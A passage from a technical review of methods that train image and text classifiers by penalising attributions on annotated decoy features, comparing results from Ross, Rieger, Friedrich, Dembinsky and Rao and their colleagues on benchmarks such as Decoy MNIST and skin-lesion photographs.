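Ross and colleagues give an interpretation of the sum in the slides of a 2017 talk that explains the zero. The sum is minus the number of classes times the cross-entropy between a uniformly random guess and the prediction, which they describe as the distance from total uncertainty. That distance is smallest when all classes are equally likely, so its slope there is zero. The penalty therefore measures how quickly the network's certainty changes with a masked feature.

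For most images this helps the penalty, because training pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1, where the penalised gradient is close to its full size. The exceptions are images near the decision boundary, where a small change to the decoy is enough to change the label. Training can also reduce the penalty by making predictions less certain, though the task loss counteracts this.

With more than two classes, effects on different classes can also cancel in the summed gradient. Suppose the network is nearly certain that a digit is a 7, and lightening a square raises the logit for 3 exactly as much as it lowers the logit for 5. The summed gradient is then close to zero, although a large enough change in shade could still change the prediction from 7 to 3. Ross and colleagues chose the sum because it gave slightly more stable results than the log probability of the predicted class, and they did not try penalising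 each class separately.

### Two rules for the same images

The simplest experiment by Ross and colleagues used images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so a network could classify every image by either the corners or the top row. They used a small network with two hidden layers, and it learned to use the corners every time they retrained it from a new random start. Input gradients and LIME both highlighted the corner pixels.

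They then masked the corners, and the large gradients moved to the top row. The change was gradual as they raised $\lambda_1$ or masked more images, and over a wide range both regions had large gradients. The network needed about 1,000 masked images, or 5% of the training set, to switch rules. Fifty were enough if every training batch included masked images. Otherwise, with fifty masked images and batches of 256, only about half the batches would include one.

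Accuracy cannot confirm that the network switched rules, because both rules give the right answer on the test images. The direct evidence is that the gradients moved, but the penalty acts on the gradients themselves. Ross and colleagues could have confirmed the switch by recolouring one corner pixel and checking whether the prediction changed, but they report no such test. They did train another network with both regions masked, and its accuracy fell to chance, as it should if it could use neither rule. But this required a penalty weight of a million, and they warn that accuracy may be misleading at that strength because the penalty may have outweighed the task loss.

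Comparing training-set sizes gives more evidence about behaviour. When Ross and colleagues masked every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. The penalty clearly changed the function that the network learned, but it did so by steering the network towards the rule it would have found anyway, which is easier than steering it away. Masking the corners reduced accuracy when training images were scarce. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn, since three pixels can have different colours in 24 ways while four corners can match in only 4.

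### Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer

The digit images with grey squares are called Decoy MNIST, after MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Each square is 4 by 4 pixels and sits in a random corner. In the training images, its brightness is $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so it is white for a 0 and almost black for a 9. In the test images, its brightness is random.

On the original digits, the network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% on the test set. With the squares and no penalty, it reached 99.6% in training and 55% on the test set. With the penalty on the squares, test accuracy returned to about 96%, as on the original digits. Ross and colleagues show this last result only in a chart, without an exact figure.

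This is good evidence about behaviour, and it does not depend on any attribution method. As a rough model, suppose the square alone decides a fraction $q$ of the test predictions, which are right one time in ten, while the rest are 96% correct. An accuracy of 55% then implies that $q$ is a little under one half. If the penalised network came within two points of 96%, $q$ is at most about 2%. The test would also have exposed the staircase-like function from the previous section, because randomly shaded squares would still change its output. Training evidently did not produce such a function, or produced one with little effect on the predicted digits. Accuracy would not reveal smaller effects that change a probability but not the predicted digit.

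The penalty worked less well on the larger decoys that Heo and colleagues used. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that such failures occur because the penalty controls the gradient only at the training points. They instead penalise the largest gradient within a distance $\epsilon$ of each training point, moving only the masked features. If that gradient never exceeds $\delta$, moving the masked features by up to $\epsilon$ can change the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. (Their bound is slightly looser, $\delta\epsilon(1 + \epsilon/2)$.) Finding the true maximum is intractable for large networks, so they approximate it by random sampling, a gradient-based search or computing an upper bound. Across their experiments, their method cut test errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods.

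Ross and colleagues also built a tabular dataset with decoy features. They paired 100 flowers from two species in the Iris dataset, each described by four measurements, with 100 breast tumours, each described by thirty. They matched each species to a different tumour class, so the flower measurements predicted the diagnosis. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, an unpenalised network averaged 92% test accuracy. When they removed the flower measurements from the test rows, the average fell to 81%. With a penalty on the flower measurements, accuracy was almost the same with or without them.

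This is closer to a counterfactual test than Decoy MNIST, because it compares the same rows with and without the decoy. But it compares average accuracy rather than individual outputs, so errors in opposite directions could offset each other.

The flower data also revealed a weakness of LIME. The unpenalised network's input gradients were large for the flower measurements, but LIME picked out only one important feature, a tumour measurement. Changing how LIME alters the inputs did not help. Ross and colleagues suspect that continuous measurements are an unusually bad case for LIME, which works best when it can switch off a few meaningful pieces of an input.

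### LIME before the penalty, gradients after it

Ross and colleagues did not test whether LIME's scores change when gradients are penalised. Their LIME explanations for the coloured images, the digits, the flower-and-tumour data and posts from two online newsgroups about religion all come from unpenalised networks. After adding a penalty, they looked only at gradients and accuracy. Their conclusion that gradients are consistent with LIME therefore concerns only unpenalised networks. The agreement may not hold under a penalty, because training then favours any function with small gradients at the training points, including functions on which LIME would give a different answer.

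Running LIME after training with the penalty would have shown little on the flower data, because LIME gave the flower measurements no importance even while the network depended on them. A held-out method can show that a network has stopped depending on a decoy only if it highlighted the decoy before the penalty. LIME did highlight the grey square on Decoy MNIST, so a second LIME map would have been informative there.

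In the master's thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) repeats these experiments and infers from test accuracy that the penalty changes why the model makes its predictions. Ross again provides no LIME maps of the penalised networks. The inference seems sound for Decoy MNIST and the flower data, because the test data broke the link between decoy and label. For the coloured images, it rests mainly on the gradients.

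A later experiment in the thesis does compare two kinds of network with small gradients. Ross penalised the gradient of the task loss at every pixel, with no annotation mask, to make networks resist adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors). The attack uses the gradient to shift each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Ross compared this penalty with defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened probabilities it produced the first time.

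On MNIST and a dataset of letters, the distilled networks' gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The attack therefore usually left the image unchanged, and the networks appeared robust. But when Ross gave them images altered using other networks' gradients, they did no better than undefended networks, and often worse. The networks with a gradient penalty kept much higher accuracy on these images. They also lost accuracy more slowly than undefended networks when the attack used their own gradients.

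Both procedures produced small gradients, but only the penalty made the output less sensitive to edits that did not depend on the tested network's gradients. The experiment concerned whole images rather than a decoy, so it bears only indirectly on masked penalties. It still confirms that a trained network can have vanishing gradients at its data and respond to edits as strongly as before.

### Penalising contextual decomposition

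Rieger and colleagues call their method contextual decomposition explanation penalisation, or CDEP. It minimises

$$-\sum_{i,c}y_{ic}\log f_\theta(x_i)_c+\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\lVert\beta(x_{i,S})-t_{i,S}\big\rVert_1 ,$$

where $S$ is a group of features in example $i$, $\beta(x_{i,S})$ is the contextual decomposition score of the group, and $t_{i,S}$ is the target that a person sets for it. The penalty grows with the absolute difference between the two. Ross and colleagues penalise each masked pixel separately, whereas this penalty can take a whole patch as one group, or treat single pixels as groups and leave their combinations free.

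Rieger and colleagues gave each digit in the training images its own colour and inverted the colours in the test images. An unpenalised network got 0.2% of the test images right, far below the 10% expected from guessing, so it was evidently following the colour almost every time. A single pixel can carry colour but not shape, so they set a target of zero for randomly sampled single pixels. They compared this penalty with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues and with a penalty on expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines drawn from the training data. They ran the same comparison on Decoy MNIST. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over thirty runs.

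| Test images | No penalty | Contextual decomposition | Input gradients | Expected gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | 0.2 | 31.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 97.8 |

On Decoy MNIST, all three penalties worked about equally well. On the coloured digits, only contextual decomposition did better than guessing, with 31.0% accuracy. Expected gradients reached 10% only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network give the same answer for every image. Even 31% is only a partial success, since a network that classified by shape alone should do about as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones. The study's code repository, *deep explanation penalization*, lists a lower figure of 25.1%, up from 0.5% without the penalty. Singh and colleagues repeat the 31.0% figure.

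A small example suggests why the gradient penalty failed. It has ten pixels, all with value 1, and two possible units in a network. A shape detector, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+\dots+x_{10}-9)$, responds only when all ten pixels are bright. A colour detector, $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{1}{10}(x_1+\dots+x_{10})\big)$, takes their average. Both output 1. The gradient for each pixel is 1 in the shape detector and 0.1 in the colour detector, so the squared gradients add up to 10 and 0.1. A gradient penalty would therefore penalise the shape detector a hundred times more. Contextual decomposition gives each single pixel a score of 0.1 in both units, because it assigns only a tenth of the $-9$ to the pixel. A penalty on these scores would treat both units equally, which fits an improvement that stopped at 31%.

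The failure also shows how much a penalty's effect depends on what the constrained attribution method measures. Rieger and colleagues report only accuracy for the coloured digits, so we can't tell whether the gradient penalty reduced the gradients without reducing the reliance on colour, which would be an explanation-specific change, or barely reduced the gradients.

Rieger and colleagues also tried CDEP on film reviews that a network had to classify as positive or negative. In one version, they inserted the word "text" into every positive training review and "video" into every negative one. In two others, the choice between "a" and "the", or between "she" and "he", indicated the label in training reviews that contained one of those words. With CDEP, accuracy on reviews without the planted pattern rose from 56.6% to 75.4% for the inserted words, from 57.8% to 68.2% for the articles and from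 64.2% to 78.0% for the pronouns. These gains are substantial, but Rieger and colleagues give no accuracy for a network trained on the original reviews, so it is hard to say how much the network still relied on the planted patterns.

One experiment used the penalty in the opposite direction, to make a network trained on records of criminal defendants give more importance to race and its interactions with other features. The aim was to let the network allow for differences between the groups. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share that the network wrongly flagged for incarceration fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants, while accuracy stayed roughly the same. These figures show that the outputs changed, but not how they would respond to a change in a defendant's recorded race.

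### Skin lesions and the Grad-CAM maps

The largest experiment used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, of which 2,282 showed cancer. About half of the photographs of harmless lesions contained a coloured patch, and none of the photographs of cancer did. Rieger and colleagues located the patches automatically by dividing each image into segments and selecting those whose colour differed clearly from typical white skin. They trained a network with a target attribution of zero for the patches. The table gives averages over three runs. AUC is the probability that the network rates a random cancerous image as more likely to be cancer than a random harmless one. F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that are correct.

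| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| No penalty, patch images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Singh and colleagues report different numbers for the same experiment. On images without patches, they give an F1 of 0.67 with no penalty, 0.45 with the gradient penalty and 0.73 with the contextual decomposition penalty. The three networks rank in the same order as in the earlier paper, but the unpenalised network does much better than it did there, and they do not explain the difference.

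Neither test set is a good measure of how much a network relies on the patches. In the full set, patches appear only beside harmless lesions, so a network that uses them gets the right answer. The other set has no patches. Neither set includes a cancerous lesion with a patch beside it, where relying on the patch could make the network miss the cancer. Rieger and colleagues could have created such images for a counterfactual test by pasting patches into existing photographs, but they don't report doing so. The network trained without the patch images had no chance to learn from them, and its AUC on patch-free images was only 0.01 higher than that of the ordinary unpenalised network. Learning the patches had therefore reduced performance on these images very little, so a penalty had little lost performance to recover.

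The poor result for the gradient penalty is hard to interpret. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients hinders the learning of relevant features. But because of memory limits, they had to use batches of 16 and a very low learning rate for this method, and could not search widely for a good penalty weight. Any of these could explain part of the poor result.

Grad-CAM, which the penalty did not use, served as a held-out method for examining the penalised network. Its maps of the unpenalised network highlight the coloured patches, and its maps of the penalised network highlight them less, wherever they lie in the image. For images without patches, the two networks' maps look very similar. Both networks also highlight rulers, which nobody had masked and which appeared, by a rough count, in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the harmless ones. The change therefore seems confined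 to the feature that the penalty targeted. This is the earliest sign in these studies that penalising one method's scores can also change another method's.

This evidence is weak, because Rieger and colleagues show a selection of heatmaps and do not measure how much of the patch area stays highlighted. The size and consistency of the effect are therefore unknown. They report that the fading was strongest for patches whose colour was far from that of white skin, and suggest that the network may recognise these more easily. Another possible reason is that they used the same colour difference to choose which segments to mask, so training may have missed some of the patches closer to skin colour.

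The two methods were also less independent here than their definitions suggest. Rieger and colleagues started from VGG16, a network already trained on everyday photographs, and kept all its convolutional layers fixed, so the contextual decomposition penalty could change only the last few layers. The feature maps that Grad-CAM combines were therefore identical with and without the penalty, and only the gradients through those last layers could differ. The patches faded in the Grad-CAM maps because these layers gave less positive weight to the feature maps that respond to patches. A faded patch could still affect the diagnosis. Grad-CAM's final ReLU can mislead here, and so can its averaging, because VGG16 feeds the cells of its feature maps separately into several further layers.

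Rieger and colleagues show no held-out attributions for the coloured digits, Decoy MNIST or the film reviews. The behavioural evidence and the held-out evidence therefore come from different experiments. Neither group ran another attribution method after the penalty in the experiments where the test data clearly exposed reliance on the decoy. Where Rieger and colleagues did run one, the test data could not show whether the network still used the patch.

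## Six training methods read by four attribution methods

Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, trained networks on Decoy MNIST in six ways, then measured each network's accuracy on test images whose squares had random shades and ran four attribution methods on it. They repeated this with Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, after adding the same squares. XIL stands for explanatory interactive machine learning, in which a person inspects a model's explanations and corrects them. The six training methods and most of the set-up come from an earlier comparison by Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*.

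### The network and the training methods

Every network had two convolutional layers, with 20 and 50 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, and then two fully connected layers. Each convolution was followed by a ReLU and a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of a feature map. The networks trained for 50 epochs on 60,000 images, and all results are means over five runs.

- The gradient penalty (RRR) is the penalty of Ross and colleagues on input gradients inside the decoy.
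- The Grad-CAM penalty (RRR-G) is $\sum_n (M_n\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathrm{GradCAM}(x_n)))^2$, where $M_n$ marks the decoy and norm rescales the heatmap.
- The influence penalty (RBR) uses influence functions, which estimate how the trained parameters would shift if a training example changed slightly. It multiplies this estimate by the input gradient and penalises the squared product at the decoy's pixels.
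- The contextual decomposition penalty (CDEP) is the method of Rieger and colleagues.
- The Grad-CAM reward (HINT), which other researchers designed for visual questions, is the mean squared difference between the rescaled heatmap and a mask that is 1 on the digit and 0 elsewhere.
- Corrected examples (CE) involve no explanation loss. The training set gains a copy of each image with random values in place of the decoy's pixels, and the original image stays in.

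Corrected examples are a useful comparison because they have no guided method, so all four attribution methods are held out.

Each explanation loss needed its own weight $\lambda$. On the digits, the weights ranged from 1 for the Grad-CAM penalty to 1,000,000 for CDEP. Friedrich and colleagues chose each weight to give the highest accuracy on the test images. This makes every method look better than it would in practice, where people often have no images in which the decoy and the label are unrelated.

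### The wrong-reason score

To measure how much of the decoy a heatmap highlights, they defined the wrong-reason score

$$\mathrm{WR}(x, M) = \frac{\mathrm{sum}\big(b_\alpha(\mathrm{norm}^+(e(x))) \circ M\big)}{\mathrm{sum}(M)},$$

where $e(x)$ is the attribution map, $M$ is 1 on the decoy's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\circ$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The function $\mathrm{norm}^+$ sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. Then $b_\alpha$ turns every value above the threshold $\alpha$ into 1 and every other value into 0. The threshold is the mean pixel value over all of an attribution method's maps for the test set. The decoy has 16 pixels, so if 4 of them exceed the threshold, the score is 25%.

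The score measures highlighted area, so a pixel just above the threshold counts as much as the brightest one. A decoy that lowers the model's output for the predicted class counts as zero, because its attributions are negative. The rescaling also hides any change in the attributions' overall size.

### Results on the digits

The table gives test accuracy and wrong-reason scores in per cent, with standard deviations.

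| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images without decoys | 98.8 ± 0.1 | – | – | – | – |
| No correction | 78.9 ± 1.1 | 23.1 ± 3.8 | 38.7 ± 4.6 | 41.3 ± 2.2 | 59.8 ± 2.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.3 ± 2.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 32.1 ± 0.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 ± 0.7 | 11.9 ± 2.1 | 1.5 ± 0.8 | 21.0 ± 3.4 | 33.3 ± 2.8 |
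| Influence penalty | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 2.0 ± 1.3 | 15.2 ± 3.8 | 17.8 ± 5.4 | 37.7 ± 3.0 |
| CDEP | 97.1 ± 0.7 | 15.0 ± 1.5 | 27.8 ± 3.8 | 6.8 ± 2.7 | 37.9 ± 3.7 |
| Grad-CAM reward | 96.6 ± 0.4 | 21.9 ± 3.1 | 46.8 ± 1.1 | 40.3 ± 2.5 | 53.8 ± 2.0 |
| Corrected examples | 98.9 ± 0.2 | 7.3 ± 1.4 | 14.7 ± 2.9 | 19.0 ± 1.4 | 36.9 ± 0.6 |

(For the Grad-CAM reward, the 2022 paper lists an input gradient score of 11.9 instead of 21.9.)

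The gradient penalty reduced the scores of both input gradients and integrated gradients to zero. These two results are not independent, but the integrated gradients score also suggests that the network's output was not just flat at the training images and steep between them, since such a network would normally have scored high. The scores of Grad-CAM and LIME fell less, from 38.7 to 13.3 and from 59.8 to 32.1 respectively.

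Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The Grad-CAM penalty reduced the Grad-CAM score to 1.5, but it reduced the input gradient and integrated gradients scores by only about half. The gradient penalty, by comparison, reduced the Grad-CAM score by two thirds.

The network's layout suggests one reason for this. If each pooling layer halves the width of the feature maps, as is usual, Grad-CAM works on a grid of 8 by 8 cells, and each cell receives information from 14 by 14 pixels. When Grad-CAM enlarges the grid, the corner cell roughly covers the decoy, but three neighbouring cells also receive information from part of the decoy. Information about the decoy's shade could pass through those neighbours, where the penalty has little effect. An input gradient, by contrast, includes every route from a pixel to the output. The rescaling in the Grad-CAM penalty also allows the value at the decoy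 to fall when the original heatmap there hasn't changed. If the heatmap is 2 at the decoy and 10 at its brightest point, the rescaled value is 0.2, and raising the brightest point to 20 halves it.

### Does the correction generalise?

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that correcting a model through one attribution method does not generalise to all others, and that scores improve mainly for the method used in training. The second claim can be tested only on the gradient penalty, the Grad-CAM penalty and the Grad-CAM reward, because the table has no scores for influence functions or contextual decomposition. Under the two penalties, the scores for every attribution method not used in training also fell, by between 44% and 100%, so transfer was substantial but incomplete. In 2022, Friedrich and colleagues interpreted much the same numbers more favourably, writing that the effect extends beyond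 the method used in training.

They also take the remaining highlights to mean that the networks still rely on wrong reasons. Test accuracy does not support this for the network trained with the gradient penalty, which reached 98.8%, the same as a network that never saw a decoy. Under the same rough model used for Ross and colleagues' results, the square alone decided about 22% of the uncorrected network's predictions and almost none of those made by the network trained with the gradient penalty.

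The results for corrected examples also cast doubt on whether these scores reflect leftover reliance on the corner. Training on corrected examples reached 98.9% accuracy without constraining any attribution method, yet it still scored 14.7 on Grad-CAM and 36.9 on LIME. The gradient penalty scored slightly lower, at 13.3 and 32.1. If these scores reflect leftover reliance, corrected examples leave at least as much of it as the gradient penalty does. It seems more likely that Grad-CAM and LIME highlight part of the corner in any network that reads the digits well.

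The gradient penalty and corrected examples differ most on input gradients, where they scored 0.0 and 7.3, and on integrated gradients, where they scored 0.0 and 19.0. The gradient penalty's extra reduction brought no gain in accuracy, so it may well be specific to those explanations. The same applies to the Grad-CAM penalty, which scored far lower than corrected examples on Grad-CAM but had lower accuracy.

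The mismatch is even larger for the Grad-CAM reward. Training with it raised test accuracy by almost 18 points, which means that many fewer predictions followed the decoy. But LIME's score fell only from 59.8 to 53.8, and Grad-CAM's own score rose.

### What a network without the decoy would score

Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2023 paper reports a wrong-reason score for a network that gains nothing by using the square. That score would resolve much of the uncertainty here, and it would probably be well above zero under some methods.

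By a rough calculation, a LIME map with no information about the decoy would score about 34.5%. The calculation treats LIME's coefficients as noise, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Once negative values are set to zero, the mean is 0.40, and 34.5% of the values exceed it. The calculation uses that mean as the threshold and ignores differences in scale between maps. It also ignores the digit, whose high attributions would raise the threshold and lower the score. Still, every training method except the Grad-CAM reward left LIME's score close to this level, between 32.1% and 37.9%.

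Grad-CAM produces false highlights for a different reason. The corner cell receives information from a quarter of the image, which often includes part of the digit. If the cell responds to a pen stroke, the heatmap shows that response over the decoy.

A network trained on plain digits would be an imperfect control, because the grey squares in the test images would be new to it and might disturb its output. A better control would be a network trained on digits with randomly shaded squares. Its training images would contain as many squares as the other networks' did, but the squares would give no information about the label.

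### Results on the clothing images

The clothing images are harder, and the training methods differ more in how much accuracy they recover. The table adds training accuracy and gives the wrong-reason scores for three of the attribution methods.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images without decoys | 98.7 | 89.1 | – | – | – |
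| No correction | 99.5 | 58.3 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.7 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 90.2 | 78.6 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| Influence penalty | 96.6 | 87.6 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 |
| CDEP | 89.8 | 76.7 | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Grad-CAM reward | 99.0 | 58.2 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 |
| Corrected examples | 99.1 | 87.7 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

The gradient penalty again recovered all the lost accuracy, but the Grad-CAM penalty and CDEP fell more than ten points short. Much of that shortfall looks like poorer learning of the clothing rather than continued use of the decoy. The squares in the training images give away the label, so a network that relied on them could have classified nearly all of those images correctly, as the uncorrected network did. The networks trained with these two penalties classified only about 90% correctly. The gap between training and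 test accuracy was 11.6 points for the Grad-CAM penalty and 13.1 for CDEP, not far above the 9.6 points for images without decoys. Repainting the square in individual images would show how much the networks still relied on it, but Friedrich and colleagues report no such test.

The asymmetry between the input gradient and Grad-CAM scores on the digits was reversed on the clothing. There, the Grad-CAM penalty reduced the input gradient score by 92%, while the gradient penalty reduced the Grad-CAM score by only 30%. The integrated gradients score still changed little under the Grad-CAM penalty, from 38.9 to 28.8. The network's layout can therefore be only part of the explanation.

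The gradient penalty and corrected examples also give similar Grad-CAM scores, 24.2 and 24.4, and both networks come close to the accuracy without decoys. The Grad-CAM penalty reduced the score to 4.6, but its network was much less accurate.

The Grad-CAM reward recovered no accuracy on the clothing, although it recovered most of the lost accuracy on the digits. Its LIME score was 51.4 on the clothing and 53.8 on the digits. Friedrich and colleagues suppose that rewarding the right region is not enough to overcome the decoy. But the chosen weight was only 0.1, compared with 1000 on the digits, and accuracy rose by 21 points when the masks covered only half of the relevant region. This improvement with less complete masks suggests a problem with tuning or unstable training.

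### Masks in the wrong place

Friedrich and colleagues used the half masks as part of a wider check on whether each method depends on what its mask marks. They also moved the mask to a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows, away from both the decoy and the digit. A method that works by constraining the decoy should gain nothing from a mask placed there.

CDEP gained 17.8 points of accuracy on the digits, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct masks. On the clothing, it gained 12.2 points, compared with 18.4 with correct masks. The gradient penalty gained 3.3 and 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs. The influence penalty lost 22.1 and 37.3 points, with very large variation, and Friedrich and colleagues suspect that training collapsed to guessing.

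We therefore can't conclude that constraining the decoy caused CDEP's recovery on the digits, because the penalty may restrain the network generally, wherever the mask lies. The same doubt applies to CDEP's held-out scores, because the paper gives no wrong-reason scores for networks with misplaced masks.

### Several penalties at once

If each penalty mainly fixes the heatmap of the attribution method it constrains, one possible remedy is to add several penalties to the loss, each with its own weight. Friedrich and colleagues tried many combinations. The table gives some of them, with wrong-reason scores for the digits and accuracy for both datasets.

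| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, clothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient penalty alone | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Gradient and Grad-CAM penalties | 0.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 29.6 | 98.1 | 86.9 |
| Gradient and influence penalties | 0.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 98.9 | 89.5 |
| All three penalties | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 98.3 | 88.4 |
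| Grad-CAM penalty and Grad-CAM reward | 1.0 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 30.1 | 94.6 | 77.3 |

Combining the penalties produces cleaner heatmaps. With all three, even LIME's score fell by about four points, although no penalty used LIME. But accuracy was no better than with the gradient penalty alone, and was slightly worse whenever the Grad-CAM penalty was included. Across all sixteen combinations on the digits, LIME's score stayed between 27.3 and 33.1, as we would expect if LIME highlights part of the corner in any network.

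Both losses in the last row act on Grad-CAM, so the other three attribution methods are held out. Compared with the Grad-CAM penalty alone, all three improved, and the input gradient score fell from 11.9 to 1.0. But accuracy on the digits fell from 97.4% to 94.6%, which means about twice as many errors. Someone choosing between these two networks by their held-out heatmaps would therefore have picked the less accurate one.

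The combinations also take longer to train. In the 2022 timings on the digits, 50 epochs took 96 seconds without correction, 178 with corrected examples, 291 with the Grad-CAM penalty, 492 with the gradient penalty and 1,009 with the influence penalty. If the extra times add up, training with all three penalties together would take about 1,600 seconds.

### The skin photographs again

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much CDEP makes coloured patches in photographs of skin lesions fade from Grad-CAM maps, which Rieger and colleagues had shown only in selected heatmaps. The effect was large, with Grad-CAM's wrong-reason score falling from 35.2 to 5.4. The score for input gradients fell only from 33.2 to 25.5, and LIME's rose from 63.6 to 67.4. The Grad-CAM penalty lowered all three scores, to 0.9 for Grad-CAM, 11.9 for input gradients and 34.7 for LIME.

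None of the six methods improved accuracy on images without patches, which was 88.4% for the uncorrected network. The uncorrected network reached 93.0% on a second test set, which had the same cancer images but used harmless lesions with patches beside them. Friedrich and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a sign that networks still use the patches. The difference between the two sets was 4.6 points without correction, 4.4 with CDEP and 3.9 with the Grad-CAM penalty, so it hardly changed even though the Grad-CAM scores fell sharply. That would fit a change in the explanations rather than in how much the networks use the patches. But the lesions with patches may also be easier to recognise for other reasons.

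### A larger test with direct measures of reliance

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, ran a similar comparison with more direct tests of behaviour. They placed Fashion-MNIST garments on photographic backgrounds and added one of three decoys: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background associated with the class, or a tint over the whole image. The decoy matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They trained a ResNet18 and a vision transformer.

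Two of their training methods constrain input gradients. One penalises the share of the gradient that lies outside the garment, and the other rewards similarity between the gradient map and the garment's outline. A third method, called sufficiency, trains the network on extra images that show only the garment on a plain background, without constraining attributions. To measure reliance, they tested each network on images with only the garment and on images with only the decoy.

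They then ran six attribution methods and measured the share of each map's total that fell on the garment. The gradient constraints raised this share by up to 14 percentage points on average. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients followed the input gradients closely, while occlusion, LIME and SHAP showed smaller and less consistent improvements. The gradient constraints raised accuracy on images with random decoys by at most 1.6 points on average, compared with up to 4.8 points for sufficiency. Sufficiency also produced the clearest shift from the decoy to the garment in the direct tests, except with the tint, which covers the garment too.

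These gradient constraints improved behaviour much less than the gradient penalty did on the simpler images. One reason may be that Ross and colleagues penalise the size of the gradient at the decoy, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues first rescale the map so that it sums to 1. If the total gradient is 1 on the garment and 1 outside it, half lies outside. Raising the garment's total to 9 reduces that share to a tenth, but the output remains as sensitive to the decoy as before. The larger networks and photographic backgrounds may also matter.

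Dembinsky and colleagues also checked how well each map matched the network's behaviour. They altered pixels in order from the highest attribution to the lowest, then in the reverse order, and compared how soon the predicted class changed. In one case, they trained a ResNet18 with all their methods together on the corner square. Accuracy with random decoys improved, the network shifted its reliance to the garment, and the maps highlighted the garment more. But the maps showed less accurately which pixels mattered to the network. Their explanation is that training shifted the maps towards the garment more than it shifted the network's behaviour.

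That would make part of the change specific to the explanations, but the same measure also fell when nothing constrained the attributions. On the background decoy at 95%, sufficiency alone improved accuracy and increased reliance on the garment, but the maps matched behaviour less well for all six attribution methods.

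## Heatmap guidance on photographs and scientific images

With real images, someone has to guess what is misleading the network and draw an annotation mask around it, and the misleading feature may extend past the mask's edge. Decoy experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter plants the square and knows exactly which pixels the network should ignore. Most studies on real images also examine the trained network with the same attribution method that guided its training, so they provide less evidence about held-out methods than the decoy experiments do.

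### Guiding with bounding boxes

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used two standard collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, in which one picture can show several kinds of object. Their annotation masks were bounding boxes, rectangles drawn around each object. They fine-tuned three versions of a ResNet-50 network and paired each with its own attribution method:

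- The standard network used gradient times input.
- A version without bias terms, the kind that Hesse and colleagues study, used integrated gradients. In such a network these equal gradient times input.
- A B-cos network computes each class score as a weighted sum of the input values, with weights that depend on the image. Its map shows each pixel's weight multiplied by its value.

All three methods can also run at a deeper layer, by treating that layer's activations as if they were the input.

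They compared four explanation losses. The $L_1$ loss is the distance between the rescaled map and the box, so it asks the map to fill the box evenly. A cross-entropy loss rewards high scores inside the box and ignores everything outside it. A third loss, adapted from Ross and colleagues, penalises squared scores outside the box. The fourth, which Rao and colleagues propose and call the Energy loss, maximises the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box,

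$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_i M_i A_i^+}{\sum_i A_i^+},$$

where $M_i$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and $A_i^+$ is the positive part of the attribution at pixel $i$. EPG (short for "energy-based pointing game") also served as a plausibility score. A second plausibility score, intersection over union, divides the area where the thresholded map and the box overlap by the total area that the two cover.

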